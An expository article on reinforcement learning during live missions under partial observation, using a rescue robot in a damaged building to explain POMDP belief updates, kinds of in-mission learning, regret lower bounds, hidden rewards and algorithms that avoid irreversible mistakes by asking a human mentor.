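# Reinforcement learning during live missions under partial observation, with feedback from people and sensors

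## What it means for a machine to learn during a mission

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many rounds, it increasingly chooses the actions that brought more reward. Engineers often do this training in a simulator or laboratory before a machine goes to work. The machine can also keep learning on the job, while it works beside people with an incomplete view of its surroundings. It then learns from whatever feedback its sensors, radio network and human teammates happen to supply.

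Learning during a mission poses a safety problem because a machine's behaviour may change after it has been tested, and the test results may then no longer apply. How much this matters depends on what changed, and "learning" can refer to several quite different changes. Direct evidence from real missions is scarce, so most of what researchers know comes from theory, simulation, laboratory robots and commercial software.

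### A robot in a damaged building

One example is a ground robot that searches a damaged building for survivors. An operator outside watches its video and can take over the controls, but the radio link fades behind thick walls. The robot carries a thermal camera and a microphone, and both produce errors.

Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the standard vocabulary in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. At each decision time the environment is in some *state*, which includes where the robot stands, which rooms hold people and which floors will bear its weight. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or scanning a room. A *reward* follows, and the state changes. The robot's *history* is the record of all its observations, actions and rewards, and its *policy* is the rule that turns this history into the next action. In a modern robot the policy is often a neural network,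 whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written $\theta$.

Somebody has to choose what the robot is rewarded for. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) modelled a robot much like this one, in an unfamiliar building with victims behind its doors. Their robot earns a fixed bonus when a scan first identifies a victim and a small reward for driving towards the nearest likely spot. It loses reward for effort and for facing the wrong way. If it never finds a victim, it misses the bonus but gets no further penalty. That is reasonable in a study of planning methods, but a rescue team would probably want a heavy penalty for wrongly declaring a building empty.

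*Exploration* means taking an action partly to find out what it does. If the robot has always driven around rubble, one attempt to climb it costs time and may reveal a shortcut. *Regret* measures what the learning cost along the way:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{\text{ref}}-r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the learner's reward at step $t$, and $r_t^{\text{ref}}$ is what a reference policy, often the best one possible, would have earned. Theorists usually take the expected value of this sum. If the robot clears 20 rooms in an hour and the reference policy would have cleared 26, the regret is six rooms. The sum measures both delays and disasters in units of reward, so it accounts for an injured survivor only if the reward does.

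### Acting without seeing the true state

The robot cannot look up which rooms hold people. The usual model for this predicament is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations, together with:

- the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$;
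- the probability $P(o\mid s',a)$ of observation $o$ when the new state is $s'$;
- a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less;
- a starting belief and, for a task of limited length, the number of steps.

The *belief state* $b(s)$ is the probability that the true state is $s$, given everything the robot has observed and done. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

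$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\eta}$$

The sum predicts the state of the world after the action. The factor in front of it weights each possible state by how likely the observation would be in that state, and $\eta$, the overall probability of that observation, makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Suppose a room holds a person with probability 0.10. The detector raises an alarm for 80% of rooms that hold someone and for 10% of empty ones. A scan moves nobody, so the prediction step changes nothing, and after one alarm the belief is

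$$b'=\frac{0.8\times 0.10}{0.8\times 0.10+0.1\times 0.90}=\frac{0.08}{0.17}\approx 0.47.$$

A second, independent alarm raises the belief from 0.47 to about 0.88. Each alarm multiplies the odds by eight, and each scan without an alarm multiplies them by two ninths, so an alarm followed by a scan without one leaves the belief at about 0.16.

This calculation assumes that the alarms are independent. If a hot pipe set off the first alarm, it will set off the second too, and the repeat adds no information. The accuracy of the rates matters just as much. If smoke has raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.4, the correct beliefs after one and two alarms are about 0.18 and 0.31, but the robot still computes 0.47 and 0.88. Bayes' rule cannot correct a wrong sensor model unless the designer has made the rate one of the hidden quantities, and learning about hidden quantities is generally hard.

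Models of search robots differ in how many of these problems they include. The two-room rescue robot in *Technical Report* (2013) has separate rates for false alarms and correct detections, much like the detector above. Lee and colleagues let both rates vary with distance, but in their model the robot always matches a reading to the right doorway, and victims don't move. In *PA-SaR* (2026), a model of several robots searching together, a robot with a clear view of a cell detects any victim or fire there without error, so success in that model is little evidence of how a team would cope with false alarms.

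A belief is useful because it lets the robot weigh a further look against acting now. The best achievable value from belief $b$ satisfies

$$V^*(b)=\max_a\Big[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b')\Big],$$

which counts the immediate reward and then the value of each belief that might follow. Lauri and colleagues illustrate it with a classic puzzle. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door blind has an expected value of −45. After one listen the better door is still worth −6.5, and after two that agree it is worth about +6.7. So the sensible agent pays to listen at least twice.

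The agent listening for the tiger knows exactly how its ears and the doors work and is unsure only where the tiger is, so its listening is not exploration in the sense that matters for safety. Lauri and colleagues similarly distinguish POMDP planning, which needs models of the world in advance, from reinforcement learning, which does without them or learns them by interacting with the world. A robot that has to drive on wet plaster to find out how its tracks behave there is in the second position.

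Even belief tracking alone takes a lot of computation. Twenty rooms, each occupied or empty, have more than a million possible combinations, and the robot's own position is also uncertain. Programs therefore approximate the belief with a sample of guesses. Lee and colleagues sampled only the robot's path and computed the rest by formula. With 10 samples, their method located the robot and its landmarks more accurately than a conventional filter with 10,000. Updating the belief gives the robot better information about the building but doesn't change any of the models it started with.

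### Four kinds of change that people call learning

| Kind of change | What changes | In the building search |
|---|---|---|
| Belief update | The probabilities of the hidden states | Two alarms make room 12 likely, so the robot goes there next |
| Adaptation through memory or context, with a frozen policy | The stored record that the policy takes as input | After two slips on wet tiles the robot slows down on them, with the same network as before |
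| Live learning | The policy's parameters, during the operation | Each takeover by the operator triggers a training step on the robot's computer |
| Between-mission update | The policy's parameters, after the operation | Engineers retrain on last month's searches, test the new policy and install it |

A belief update does not change the tested policy. It can lead the robot into a room unlike any that the testers tried, but they could have given the policy the same belief before the mission and observed the resulting action.

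Adaptation through context is harder to classify. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that solve new tasks without changing their parameters, by taking their own record of actions and observations as input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,C_t)$, where $C_t$ is the context and $\theta$ stays fixed, whereas live learning allows $\theta_{t+1}\neq\theta_t$. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which studies language models that adapt in this way, states in its definitions that the policy induced by the context differs from one episode to the next although the parameters do not. Testing a robot with an empty memory therefore covers only one of a great many possible values of $C_t$.

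Context can also become outdated. Run and Ding focus on a world that changes while the record builds up, so once-useful evidence becomes misleading and may become useful again if old conditions return. A robot that has recorded six false alarms near the boiler room has good reason to discount a seventh there, but no reason to discount the first alarm in another wing.

A machine with frozen parameters can still retain what it learns. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning for Robots* that where a machine stores what it has learned and how long it keeps it are separate design choices. An external memory can persist across tasks without any training, while a parameter change can vanish at the next reset. To find out where an improvement came from, they propose a test for each kind of storage. The tester removes the supplied examples, clears the running memory, blocks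 retrieval of past episodes or restores the old parameters, then checks whether the new behaviour disappears. An operator could use the same operations to return the robot to its originally tested state, provided somebody kept a copy of the old parameters.

Live learning changes the rule that was tested, and the robot acts on the new rule before anyone has tested it. Because the same parameters serve many situations, a correction in a corridor can alter what the robot does on a staircase. Freezing most of the network reduces the number of parameters that can change but does not eliminate this problem. A single-robot learner in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) keeps its large pretrained model frozen and trains a smaller component online. It does this in a training session, not a mission, but by Huang and colleagues' definition any such update counts as a change of parameters, however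 much of the system stays fixed.

An update between missions also changes the tested rule, but the new rule is tested before the machine uses it. Gazi and colleagues treat learning within and between deployments as parts of one cycle, and they note that the two can overlap, since engineers may retrain on early data while the machine is still at work. For safety, the distinction between the two therefore depends more on whether a test comes before use than on whether the robot was switched off in the meantime.

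A machine that learns during a mission also follows a fixed rule if the learning algorithm is counted as part of the machine. It then maps each whole history to an action, which is all that Gazi and colleagues' definition of a policy requires. This does not make testing much easier, because the test would have to cover possible training histories as well as the situations in which the machine then acts, and there are vastly more combinations of the two than situations alone. A frozen policy with a long memory has a milder version of the same problem.

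### What the robot can learn from

The outcome of the task is the most direct signal, but it often arrives last. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators labeled the outcomes, and the learner received a reward of 1 when it finished successfully and 0 otherwise. A building search has nobody who could supply those labels. Everyone knows when the robot finds a survivor, but if it passes an unconscious person behind a cabinet, it receives the same zero as for an empty room, and people may not discover the miss until days later.

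Onboard sensors produce readings constantly, but each measures only a proxy for the quantity of interest. A thermal camera detects heat, which a radiator also gives off. Wheel slip shows that the last metre was slippery, but not whether the next slab will hold.

Network data, such as signal strength, delay and lost packets, show that the link has degraded but not why. A thick wall and a hostile jammer can produce similar readings for a machine inside a building. A bad link also makes the other signals harder to interpret, because silence from the operator may then mean approval, distraction or a lost connection.

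*Evaluative feedback* is a person's judgement of how well the machine is doing, given as a score or a button press. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat every such judgement as dependent on what the person knows, how tired they are, what the interface shows them, and what state the learner is in. An operator may give a low score because the robot made a bad turn, or because the video froze ten seconds earlier. Metz and colleagues add that matching feedback to the right action is also a challenge.

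In an *intervention*, the operator temporarily takes control, which also gives the robot an example to copy, though possibly a poor one. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with dexterous hands, treats takeovers as data of mixed quality because misalignment occurs at handover and the operator needs time to adapt to the robot's body. Interventions also provide no information about errors that the operator didn't notice, or noticed while the link was down.

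Some systems use physiological measurements so that people don't have to give feedback deliberately. When people perceive an error, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is involuntary and does not interrupt the task. However, many earlier systems had to be calibrated for each user. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning of robotic manipulation with twelve separately trained decoders, although signal quality varied widely between people. The response also depends on the person perceiving the error, so an operator who cannot see the hidden survivor will not produce one when the machine misses that survivor.

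### Why some researchers want machines to adapt in operation

No test programme covers everything a machine will meet. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), on fleets of robots that share experience, notes that real use is "not a fixed test distribution" because new objects, new users and rare failures keep turning up. *Position* (2026) argues that if a machine cannot be optimal and still receives a reward signal after deployment, ignoring that signal until people decide to retrain it means giving up performance indefinitely.

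Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory make a military version of the argument in two papers for the same NATO symposium. Both concern command and control, in which commanders and their staffs plan operations, issue orders and follow what happens. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) expect staffs to decide faster, in less well-defined situations, with units that jamming or distance has cut off from one another. Software would need to adapt to these conditions, but if it adapted unaided it would lack people's common sense and moral judgement. The researchers therefore propose *interactive machine learning*, in which people steer the learner through instructions, demonstrations, corrections and ratings. Such a system could also keep what it has learned when staff rotate out.

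In the companion paper, *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine planning software that could learn from virtually every interaction with its users, but warn that not all of those interactions would lead to effective and stable behaviour. They propose that trained leaders control when the software adapts and from which inputs, with more human guidance whenever it enters a new environment.

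Both papers set out a programme but report no trials of it, and they make a stronger case for adaptation in general than for live learning. McDowell and colleagues illustrate their vision with short fictional accounts. In one, jamming starts early and the software offers a major three revised plans. A belief update and replanning could produce these with frozen parameters. In another, a staff officer's team works out after the mission why the jamming came as a surprise, then corrects the estimates of enemy capability, so the update happens between missions. Madison and colleagues list the choice between policies learned in advance and online learning as an open question. They expect small applications within about five years and more advanced ones by 2040, and cite the military's requirements for testing and validation.

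The case for learning during the mission itself is that some surprises cannot wait for the next update. McDowell and colleagues assume that enemy forces will also be learning in the field. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) argues that predictions in an operational environment are fragile against rare events with large consequences, so command systems should be able to improve from volatility. Rare events are hard to learn from, though, because a learner gets few examples, and perhaps only one.

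A learner has less freedom to explore during a live mission than in simulation. Gazi and colleagues contrast live settings with a program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, where crashes do no harm, and then deployed it as a fixed controller. When a learner deals with people, the risk of harming them, burdening them or driving them away limits how much it may try out. The search robot faces that limit on every damaged floor. To learn from experience, with 95% confidence, that a certain kind of cracked slab gives way less than 5% of the time, it would need 59 crossings in a row without a collapse. If the true rate were exactly 5%, 59 crossings would cause about three collapses on average. One search may include only a dozen such slabs, and there may be survivors underneath.

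## What theory says about learning from partial observations and irreversible mistakes

A robot that needs 59 crossings to judge the safety of a cracked slab learns little from each one, and any crossing may be its last. Theorists have mostly studied these two difficulties separately. Most work on learning from partial observations lets the learner start again after every attempt, and most work on irreversible mistakes lets it see the true state. A robot in a damaged building can't start again or see the true state.

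### The hidden combination lock

The standard example of how bad partial observation can be is a combination lock that gives no clues. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a task in which each complete attempt, or *episode*, has $H$ steps with $A$ possible actions at each step. The hidden state starts good and stays good only while the learner takes the one correct action at every step. A single wrong action makes it bad until the episode ends. The observations have the same probabilities in both states until the last step, when a reward of 1 shows that every action was correct.

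A comparable task for the search robot would be to restore the building's power by setting 19 unmarked four-position switches, with a lamp that lights only when all 19 are right. A failed attempt rules out one sequence of settings without showing which switch was wrong, so the learner can do no better than try sequences one by one. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) uses problems of this kind to prove that, for some POMDPs with only a handful of states and observations, every algorithm needs on the order of $A^{H-1}$ episodes for an even chance of finding a policy within 1/4 of the best value. With $A=4$ actions and $H=20$ steps, that is $4^{19}\approx 2.7\times10^{11}$ episodes, up to a constant. At one attempt a minute, that many episodes would take about half a million years.

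Suppose instead that a light showed, after each switch, whether the settings so far were right. The learner would then fail at most 57 times, because each failure would rule out one of a switch's three wrong positions. The task is just as long, but the observations along the way now carry information about the hidden state.

The bound covers every algorithm, so a better memory or a larger neural network does not help with the lock. It applies whether the machine learns by changing its parameters or by consulting a stored record. The difficulty lies entirely in learning the model, not in tracking a belief with a known model, because a robot that already knew the combination would just enter it.

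### Observations that reveal a little

Real sensors usually reveal something, and theorists have worked out how much is enough. The search robot's detector raised an alarm for 80% of occupied rooms and 10% of empty ones. As a matrix, with a column for each state and rows for "alarm" and "no alarm", that is

$$\mathbb{O}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.1\\ 0.2 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The smallest *singular value* of a matrix is the smallest factor by which it can scale the length of a vector. Here it measures how much of the difference between two hidden states shows up in the observations. It is about 0.69 for this detector, but drops to about 0.39 if smoke raises the false-alarm rate to 0.4. If the false-alarm rate equaled the rate of correct alarms, it would be zero, and no number of scans could tell the two states apart.

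Jin and colleagues require at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and require the smallest singular value of the observation matrix to be at least some $\alpha>0$ at every step. Liu and colleagues call such a problem *weakly revealing*. A learner only needs to be able to use many observations to tell apart any two mixtures of states that have no state in common, so a single observation need not identify the state.

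Liu and colleagues give a simple algorithm for this case:

1. Keep every model of the world under which the past observations were almost as likely as under the best-fitting model.
2. Among those models, pick the one that promises the highest reward, and follow its best policy for one episode.
3. Add the new observations to the record and drop the models that no longer fit.

They prove that after $k$ episodes, with high probability, the total regret is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times a polynomial in $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The exponential term disappears because the learner can find out at which step its model went wrong, as it could with the small light on the switches.

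The second step of this algorithm is deliberately optimistic, in that the learner tries the plan that could turn out best among those the evidence has not yet ruled out. This is an efficient way to explore in a simulator, but on a damaged floor it leads the learner to favour an untested shortcut until it finds out from experience that the shortcut collapses.

A single observation often does not reveal the state. An empty room and a room with a survivor behind a cabinet look the same to a thermal camera until the robot drives around the cabinet. Liu and colleagues cover such cases by requiring only that $m$ successive observations, with suitable actions in between, reveal the state. They prove that some of these problems require on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes with any algorithm. With $A=4$ actions, that is 16 episodes when $m=3$ and about 260,000 when $m=10$. Their algorithm for this case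 eventually finds a good policy, but it does not perform well during the search because it follows a promising policy for part of an episode and then acts at random to gather information. Its regret therefore generally grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

Later work shows that better algorithms can remove only some of this cost. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, proved that when the state takes two or more steps to reveal itself, the hardest problems require at least on the order of

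$$\frac{(S^{3/2}+SA)\,O^{1/2}A^{m-1}}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, where $S$ is the number of hidden states and $O$ the number of possible observations. Halving $\alpha$ thus quadruples the bound. When the learner sees the state, the corresponding number grows only in proportion to $S$. Chen and colleagues also found a difference in regret. If one observation is revealing, known algorithms keep regret over $T$ episodes to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. If it takes several, no algorithm with a polynomial guarantee can do better than about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million episodes, leaving out constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

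A polynomial amount of experience can still be impossible to collect. For the roughly one million combinations of 20 rooms, $S^{3/2}$ is about a billion before any of the other factors. This count ignores the structure of a real building, where a robot that learns how its detector behaves in one room has learned something about the next. A method that exploits this structure may need far less experience, but these theorems do not guarantee it.

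Computing time is a further problem. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the model is known, so no efficient general method is known. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm, like all others for large classes of POMDPs, is computationally inefficient. Jin and colleagues found an exception in which both the amount of experience and the computing time stay polynomial, but it requires that actions have completely predictable effects and that different states produce distinguishable observations. It does not cover missions in rubble, where the effects of actions are not predictable.

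All of these guarantees assume repeated episodes in the same unknown environment, with a fresh start each time. That describes training in a simulator quite well but a series of missions less well, because each building is a different environment and a single mission supplies only one episode. Jin and colleagues cite a 2005 algorithm by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour for POMDPs without resets. The experience it needs grows exponentially with a certain horizon time, which Jin and colleagues say is unavoidable without further restrictions.

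### Bayesian learning of an unknown world

A designer who knows something about buildings can give the robot that knowledge as a *prior*, a probability for each possible model of the world. The robot then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, just as it updates its belief about the rooms.

Suppose a robot's detector has a false-alarm rate of either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal prior probability. The robot scans five rooms that firefighters have already found empty and gets two alarms. The probability of that particular sequence of results is $0.1^2\times0.9^3\approx0.0073$ under the low rate and $0.4^2\times0.6^3\approx0.0346$ under the high one, so the probability of the high rate rises to about 0.83. The update works this well only because the firefighters had already checked the rooms. In unchecked rooms, two alarms could equally mean a smoky building or two survivors.

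*Posterior sampling* uses such probabilities to explore. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one complete model at random according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. In the example, it would act as though the false-alarm rate were 0.4 in about five episodes out of six. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to POMDPs in which the effects of actions and the behaviour of the sensors are both unknown. The learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. In general it also grows exponentially with the length of an episode, which the paper proves is unavoidable. If the observations are weakly revealing and there are no more hidden states than possible observations, the bound becomes polynomial.

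So a prior does not help with the combination lock problem unless it already contains information about the combination. The guarantee is also an average over environments drawn from the prior, so the robot can still do very poorly in a kind of building that has low probability under the prior. The guarantee again depends on repeated episodes, but acting on a randomly drawn model can lead the robot somewhere fatal, after which there are no more episodes.

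### When the reward itself is hidden

Liu et al. and Jin et al. assume that the learner can compute its reward from what it observes. The search robot often cannot, for example when it passes an unconscious person without noticing.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) models this problem as a *monitored* Markov decision process, in which a second process, the monitor, determines what reward the learner sees. When the environment produces a reward $r^E$, the learner receives $\hat r^E$, which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that the reward is not visible. The monitor has its own state, which the learner can influence. In one example, the learner must first push a button, and take a penalty for doing so, before it can see the rewards it needs. For the robot, the monitor might be the radio link. The operator's ratings arrive only when the robot is within range, so it may be worth driving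 back to a stairwell to receive them.

An invisible reward is different from a reward of zero. Suppose a basement search is worth 10 every time, but the rating gets through only half the time. A robot that records silence as zero will estimate the basement's value at 5 and may learn to avoid it. If silence tended to follow failures instead, the robot would overvalue the basement. *Beyond Optimism* similarly treats hidden rewards as a different problem from sparse ones. In a task with sparse rewards, the many zeros are real measurements.

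Older models of missing rewards are a poor fit for a link that comes and goes partly at random. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), work on active reinforcement learning assumes that the learner can always see the reward if it accepts a penalty, and work on human feedback assumes that the reward is either always or never available.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem hopeless when the rewards are never visible. In other cases, a learner can fit a model to the rewards it sees and use the model's estimates where it sees none. The simplest such model, a table, requires the learner to have seen the reward for every action in every state at least once. That includes actions that destroy the robot, so the requirement makes sense only if somebody can restart the robot or if no action is fatal.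 Mon-MDPs also assume that the learner can see the state of the environment, but a mission can hide both the state and the reward.

### Heaven or Hell

Nearly all of these methods tolerate mistakes because the learner can make up for them in a later episode. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens when there is no later episode. The learner chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing beforehand indicates which is which.

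Suppose one outcome gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. Whatever rule the learner follows, the outcomes can be assigned to the two choices so that it chooses wrongly with probability at least one half. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is then at least $(T-1)/2$, which grows linearly with the length of the mission. The learner can work out the assignment from the first reward after its choice, but it can no longer undo that choice.

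Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls such states *traps* and concludes that most known methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The POMDP theorems make the second kind of assumption because they rely on repeated episodes.

Plaut and colleagues identify a less obvious way that a guarantee can fail to account for irreversible mistakes. Some definitions of regret compare the learner with a reference policy only from the states the learner has already reached. Once the learner is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so by that measure it performs perfectly. A claim of low regret for a robot therefore means little unless we know whether the reference policy starts from the robot's current state or from the beginning of the mission.

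Other researchers give the learner enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster. Some specify exactly which actions are forbidden, as with a shield, while others supply a policy known to be safe. Both approaches require the designer to identify the traps before the mission. A third option is to let the learner ask someone who knows.

### Why average regret is the wrong measure

The usual aim in learning theory is to make the average regret per step approach zero. For irreversible harm this is much too weak. Suppose that a machine avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step, while a perfectly safe supervisor does so with probability 1. The average shortfall is only 0.001, but the chance that the machine gets through 1,000 steps is

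$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

To have a 99% chance over the same mission, it would need a probability of about 0.99999 at each step.

A risk per step that shrinks as missions get longer may still be too high, because the total risk over the mission has to approach zero, not just the average. If the risk were $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each step of a mission of $T$ steps, the average risk would tend to zero. But a mission of 10,000 steps would have a risk of 1% per step, and the probability of completing it would be $0.99^{10{,}000}$, which is less than $10^{-43}$.

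### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets that aim for a machine with a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows on request the action they would take. Asking lets the machine learn about an action without trying it, so it can find out that a slab is dangerous without driving across it.

At each step $t$ the machine sees a situation $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole mission, and the regret is the mentor's product minus the machine's:

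$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The machine never sees the payoffs, because the world shows only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues require $R_T$ to approach zero as missions get longer, and the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the machine gradually becomes self-sufficient.

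Their first theorem shows that, in general, a machine that asks so rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To see why, suppose the situation is a single number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and 1 in 20,000 at its centre, which makes 1 in 40,000 on average. A machine that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each adds very little risk, but the machine's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all of them is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

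The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. A rule such as "cross if the crack is narrower than $c$" is simple in this sense, because one number describes it, whereas a rule that changes 10,000 times without pattern is not. The other assumption is *local generalization*, which means that an answer for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

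$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The left side is the change in safety when the machine in situation $x$ copies what the mentor would do in situation $x'$. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant $L$. The example with 10,000 sections satisfies this inequality, so local generalization alone is not enough to protect the machine. A simple mentor alone is not enough either. Plaut and colleagues prove that without some assumption of this kind, the machine would have to make no mistakes, which is impossible even with a policy class of limited complexity.

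With both assumptions, a fairly natural rule works:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and proposes an action.
2. The machine looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the machine asks the mentor, does what the mentor does and stores the answer.
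4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The machine also queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the answers. The ordinary algorithm keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the threshold keeps the harm from each one below about $L\varepsilon$, so the total harm is at most the product of the two. If the designer sets the threshold according to the length of the mission, this total tends to zero as missions get longer. Risk still accumulates within each mission, so the result doesn't imply that a given robot gets safer as its mission goes on.

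### High reward without resets

Avoiding catastrophe is not enough for a rescue team, because a robot that stays at the entrance may be perfectly safe but find nobody. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended the result to reward, in environments with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible actions. They define regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned by acting from the start, minus the total reward the machine earns on its own path. A machine in Hell whose mentor would have reached Heaven therefore has a regret of $T-1$.

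The proof starts with a learner that sees the correct action after every step, and shows that it still does well if it sees the correct action only at randomly chosen steps. Adding the threshold rule then makes this learner avoid catastrophe.

The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the machine never uses the payoffs, the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, all at once. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the payoff stand for the probability of moving into any chosen set of states. A machine that nearly matches the mentor on all such payoffs has to visit nearly the same states as the mentor, and so collects nearly the same reward. The regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the total regret in safety. The safety term shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes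 to describe a situation. Multiplying by $T$ gives

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

for the regret, apart from constants and logarithms, and the same power of $T$ for the number of questions. The 2024 algorithm had a larger exponent for questions, $(4n+1)/(4n+2)$. For $n=1$ and a million steps, the improvement is from about 100,000 questions to about 32,000.

The exponent is below 1 for every $n$, so the proportion of steps with a question eventually falls to zero, though this may take a long time. The table leaves out constants and assumes the robot takes ten steps a second, so a million steps last about 28 hours.

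| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Average time between questions | Mission length at which 1% of steps need a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2 seconds | $10^{8}$ steps |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 0.56 seconds | $10^{16}$ steps |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 0.19 seconds | $10^{44}$ steps |

At ten dimensions, the theorem allows questions at more than half of the machine's steps. It also guarantees almost nothing about reward, because it allows an average loss of about 0.53 per step when a step can earn at most 1. These are worst-case limits, and a practical system might ask much less often, but the theorem does not guarantee that. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, so it has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They trace the exponent to the number of questions needed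 to cover an $n$-dimensional space, and suggest that data collected in advance could reduce it considerably. For a rescue robot, that would mean answering most of the questions in training, before the mission.

### Earlier Bayesian proposals for asking

An agent can decide when to ask for help by measuring how far a situation is from those it has already seen. Alternatively, it can ask when an action would be safe in some of the worlds it still considers possible but unsafe in others. With this second rule, a robot that knows how concrete floors behave could judge a new corridor without having seen one like it, which the distance rule does not allow.

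Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound for a learner of this kind when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues explain that this guarantee is stronger than theirs in one respect. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, Kosoy's learner can eventually come close to the best possible reward, even when the mentor does not. Plaut's learner is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance. However, Kosoy's regret bound is proportional to the number of states, and 20 rooms already have a million states.

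Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also combines Bayesian inference with requests for help. Plaut and colleagues describe this line of work as mainly about safety. Any reward guarantees it gives compare the learner with a reference only from the states the learner has already reached, so a learner in Hell could still satisfy them.

According to Plaut and colleagues, any Bayesian approach needs a prior that includes the true world or something close to it, and a machine that can compute or approximate the updated probabilities. In a damaged building, failing to meet the first requirement is more dangerous. If every world in the prior has sound stairs, no observation can raise the probability of weakened stairs above zero. The stairs may then count as safe in every world the robot considers, so it will not ask for help. The distance rule avoids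 the need for a list of possible worlds, but it requires a known class of mentor policies and a reliable measure of similarity.

### How the assumptions fare in a mission

The theorems about the distance rule assume that the mentor answers every question before the machine acts. A radio link that fades behind thick walls breaks this assumption. The rooms deepest inside the building are both the least familiar and the hardest to reach by radio, so the robot is most likely to lose contact where it most needs advice. If 1% of the 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional case went unanswered, the robot would face about 320 situations with no close precedent and no advice. It could stop and wait, but waiting may be unsafe on a weakening floor or near a fire.

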